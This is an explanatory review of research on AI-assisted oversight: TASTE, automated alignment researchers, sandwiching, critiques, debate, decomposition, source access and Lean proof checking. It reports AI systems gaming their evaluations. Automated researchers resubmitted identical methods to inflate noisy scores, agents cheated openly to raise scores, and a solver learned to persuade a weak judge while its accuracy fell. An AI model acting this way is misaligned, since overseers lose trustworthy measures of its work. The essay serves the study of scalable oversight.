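TASTE is the closest of these tests to supervising AI research, because nobody can look up whether a safety proposal is good. Many proposals concern the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a strong and confident preference, and asked 19 models to predict it. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human expert would have been right 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time.

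Even the 60% may overstate the models' skill. If all 19 models had guessed once on each of the 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 probably has some skill, because when it reasoned for longer its score rose from 48% to 60%, and rose by a similar amount in a version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

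The pattern of Fable 5's errors is more worrying than their number. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to pick the proposal that answered the question most directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

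With only 18 pairs, chance may explain part of the shortfall. But training usually compares answers to the same question, and the models did worst on those comparisons. Training with a grader that is right 60% of the time would slowly improve a model's proposals if the grader's errors were random, but would make them worse if the grader reliably picked the wrong proposal of two.

Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences did not reliably help. Baig and colleagues report that models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A model trained on the same preferences could learn the same shortcut, and ownership bias would then enter the reward.

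The human judgments have limits too. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety and sometimes scored proposals outside their own area. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong, a discussion forum, calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The reader also objected that Fable 5 wrote very little and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores, but it is unclear which would rise more.

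### Research with a score

AI systems did much better at safety research when they could measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five copies worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

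The researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward. The best methods for all ten faults also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen.

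For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people worked on. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, although the paper's own figure for the AI researchers is 82%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the AI systems, because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts per fault, while people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. They add that the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

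Some of the AI researchers tried to benefit from that luck. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the system had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a higher score. This is the main way to exploit random error. If someone submits identical work ten times and keeps the best score, that score will be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations of the noise too high. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

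Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the AI researchers had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods did not carry over to other tests. Benchmarks with different flaws work like graders who don't share a bias, because a trick that exploits a flaw in one is less likely to raise scores on the others.

Even so, the ability to follow instructions, which the score did not reward, appears to have got worse. It fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but if the ten results were independent and training had no effect, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand tries. They weren't fully independent, since some faults shared a starting model, but the pattern is hard to dismiss as chance. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities, but their check could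 miss a drop of up to about 11 points.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this same audit score, so the result may overstate the improvement.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that success of this kind may not extend to research that people can't easily check. It warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. A post with the same title traces the danger to shared errors. Copies of one model have the same training, their studies rest on the same assumptions, and the people who check those studies share biases. Reviewers who treat ten such studies as independent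 evidence will be far too confident in the conclusion.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes milder versions of these problems in three case studies. Some AI agents cheated openly when told to raise a score, and the scores often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what the agents had done.

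## Can assistance let weaker graders judge like specialists?

AI assistance often makes non-experts more accurate, but there is little sign that it makes them as accurate as specialists. In several studies, the non-experts would have done as well by accepting the AI's answer. Assistance seems to help most when it gives people evidence they can check, and least when it gives a verdict.

### The sandwiching experiment

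In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such assistance. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model's ability is sandwiched between that of non-experts and that of specialists. The non-experts supervise the model using any methods they can devise, but get no help from the specialists, who check the result afterwards. For example, people without medical training might try to get a model to give only sound health advice, and clinicians would then judge the advice. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in if models come to know more than any specialist, except that here specialists can catch the non-experts' mistakes.

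A reader of Cotra's post compared this to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but centuries of practice have not produced a good way to combine their knowledge.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment. Non-experts answered multiple-choice questions with the help of an Anthropic chatbot. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about long stories that participants had only five minutes to read.

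| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) suggests measuring an oversight method by the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision. By that measure, the chatbot closed about 55% of the gap on exam questions and 63% on story questions. But these results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who did too well without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors could not. No specialists took part, and the researchers used answer keys in their place.

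A sandwiching experiment's result is only as trustworthy as the specialists' verdicts. Suppose specialists are right on 80% of yes-or-no items, and assistance raises non-experts' true accuracy from 70% to 90%. If the two groups' errors are independent, the non-experts' agreement with a specialist rises only from 62% to 74%. Non-experts who were always right would agree with the specialist 80% of the time, so they would score lower than people who copied the specialist's mistakes.

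Errors that the model shares with the specialists do more harm. If both learned the same outdated rule, non-experts who accept everything the model says will appear to supervise it well. If the specialists have a real dispute, the non-experts have no single verdict to reach. The experiment works best on questions that specialists agree about or can check independently, which leaves out many of the questions that are hardest to supervise.

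### Did the first participants judge or defer?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from the first experiment. On exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggested a simple strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

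A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. If people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, they get about 57% right, which is what they scored alone. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right 57% of the time when simply asked, their accuracy becomes 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what they scored with the model. The close match is partly luck, since knowledge isn't all-or-nothing, but the calculation doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is right.

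The same calculation for story questions gives 72%, below the actual 77%. On those questions, participants could check the model's answers by asking it for a quotation and looking for it in the story.

The difference matters once a model outperforms every specialist and nobody can check its answers. Cotra expects that methods that have worked across several fields and skill levels would probably keep working. But a method that depends on people knowing things the model doesn't will help less as models learn more.

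### AI-written critiques

A critique lists possible faults in an answer and leaves the grader to decide whether they are real. This could help crowd raters, who often miss errors on their own. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early example, CriticGPT (2024), which did better than individual people. But people working with it did no better than it did alone.

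Critiques can be wrong too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. A specialist can dismiss the rest, but a non-expert may not be able to. AI reviewers also made the same criticism of the same part of a paper far more often than human reviewers did, so a second AI critique adds less than a second person's.

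A shared critique can also make graders agree more without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Nobody knows the correct rating, and the four may have anchored on the critique. The example covers only one conference paper, but a researcher who measured only agreement would have counted the critique as a success.

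Critiques can make a weak grader harder to fool during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. A second copy of the trained model argued that each solution was wrong, and the judge then decided whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward increased with how often the judge sided with it, and the critic received the rest.

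Without a critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the answer key gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because their length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevented the critic from fully explaining subtle errors.

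### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In early experiments, debate worked best when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the advantage shrank when judges could read the text too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding the relevant passage.

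*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were members of the public, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single model that defended the wrong statement half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

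The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages imply 92 judges, which puts the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy at about 47% to 67%, so judges who had read a debate may have done no better than a coin toss. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time on the same topics before it read any debate, so anyone who could trust it would have done far better by asking it.

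Combining the judges' verdicts helped more. Votes weighted by each judge's confidence were right 65.3% of the time, but letting judges discuss the debate in groups did not improve accuracy. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues tried a one-turn version in which people checking facts saw two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. Participants were about as accurate with the write-ups as without help, perhaps because they ignored both.

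### Splitting an answer into checkable parts

A question that is too hard for a non-expert may break down into smaller questions that a non-expert can answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answer them and state its confidence in each answer. Where its confidence was below 80%, members of the public gave their own answers. The model then combined all the answers into one.

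The researchers tried this on the questions where the model's confidence was lowest. Accuracy was higher than that of people working alone by 25 percentage points on long stories, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on questions that required a web search, but it was 42 points lower on GPQA science questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight sources.

The method failed most clearly when the parts left out what people had to judge. People had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive, but the model split the conversation by subject, for example into questions about gardening advice. None of the parts dealt with deception, and accuracy didn't improve. Someone could likewise split the diet answer into true statements about fat, calories and enzymes without checking whether the advice suits a patient who is losing weight. Proofs are easier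 to split because each step has to follow from earlier ones, which may be why checking one module at a time helped GPT-5.5 find errors in First Proof's solutions.

### Access to sources

In Jain and colleagues' study, people judged accuracy best when they saw evidence without a conclusion. The study's assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was accurate. On 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help and 73.3% for people who saw only the search results and quotations.

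When the assistant's verdict was right, the evidence alone raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

Access to sources worked less well for people who had already seen an answer. In one of Recchia and colleagues' studies, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then did about 20 minutes of online research. Their final answers were right 73% to 74% of the time, and the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong. A list of research questions written by GPT-4 didn't help.

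Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to prove that seeing an answer first holds good researchers back, but the result fits Jain and colleagues' finding that verdicts mislead. Showing graders the sources before any verdict would be sensible.

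### More accurate, or just more agreeable?

The main objection to this assistance is that graders may defer to the assistant instead of understanding the answers themselves, as Hwang and colleagues' near-experts may have done. If the assistant is usually right, graders become more accurate whether they understand or merely defer.

Recchia and colleagues' other study helps separate the two. 192 people each answered four questions on the same subjects, talked to an OpenAI model, then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly one of each person's four wrong. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%.

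On the questions the model got wrong, people gave the right answer in 72 of 192 cases (38%). In 20 of those 72, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, about a fifth of the model's errors, people reached the right answer through careful questioning, either by exposing contradictions in what the model said or by piecing the answer together from what it told them. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers caught more of its errors, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

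One reply to the objection is that researchers should judge assistance by accuracy on the cases where the assistant is wrong. Deference gains nothing there. But someone who rejected everything the assistant said would get a perfect score on those cases, so a fair test also has to count the correct answers that people reject. If the assistant is right with probability m, and people are right with probability r when it is right and w when it is wrong, then

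overall accuracy = mr + (1 − m)w

People do better than pure deference, which would score m, only if the errors they correct outnumber the correct answers they reject.

| Assistance | Assistant alone | People, when assistant is right | People, when assistant is wrong | People overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict, Jain and colleagues | 60.5% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Conversation, Recchia and colleagues | 75% | 82% | 38% | 71% |

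The figures of 82% and 38% follow from the published totals.

Better assistants make this test harder to pass. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and people correct 64% of its errors, accuracy rises by 3.2 percentage points. But that gain disappears if they also reject more than 3.4% of its correct answers. Jain and colleagues' raters gave the wrong verdict in 21% of the cases where the assistant was right. One solution is to ask people only about the cases where the assistant is unsure. When Jain and colleagues did this with evidence and majority voting, accuracy on all their sentences rose from 87.7% for the assistant alone to 91.3%.

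This requires an assistant whose confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model's confidence did not predict its accuracy on deception, and sending questions to people raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 points. The benefit can also disappear as raters improve. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with a verdict and a confidence score made the raters worse.

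### When a computer checks the proof

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of accepting a false answer. If that chance is at most 30% for every check, regardless of earlier results, a false answer will pass five checks at most 0.3⁵ of the time, or about once in 400. The 30% limit is hard to guarantee. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people who talked to the model ended up with the wrong answer in 62% of the cases where the model was wrong.

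Proof checkers such as Lean give a nearly perfect guarantee that a proof is correct. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. People can therefore rely on a proof they don't understand without trusting whoever wrote it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far assistance can go. Levent Alpöge released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean written with Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes how dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own computers and Lean's community certified it within a day, although Alpöge had not yet mastered the whole argument.

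The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and an early Lean version of the statement had a possible flaw. Lean has to give the function a value even at 1, where it is really infinite. If that value had been zero, 1 would have counted as a counterexample and made the formal hypothesis false for a trivial reason. Mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point. Experts had settled this wording before Alpöge's proof existed, so he could not have chosen a statement that was easier to prove.

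A checker can also help a non-expert find a gap in their own work. Hiroki Fukui, the psychiatrist who wrote the article, had submitted a long proof that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it without finding an error and suggested formalising it in Lean. When Fukui did so with AI help, the last step required a claim that the original paper had never proved.

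Few answers in medicine or law can be stated this precisely. As Fukui points out, a computer can rerun a clinical study's analysis, but it cannot determine whether a doctor's judgment was wise or whether a measurement reflected what it was meant to measure.
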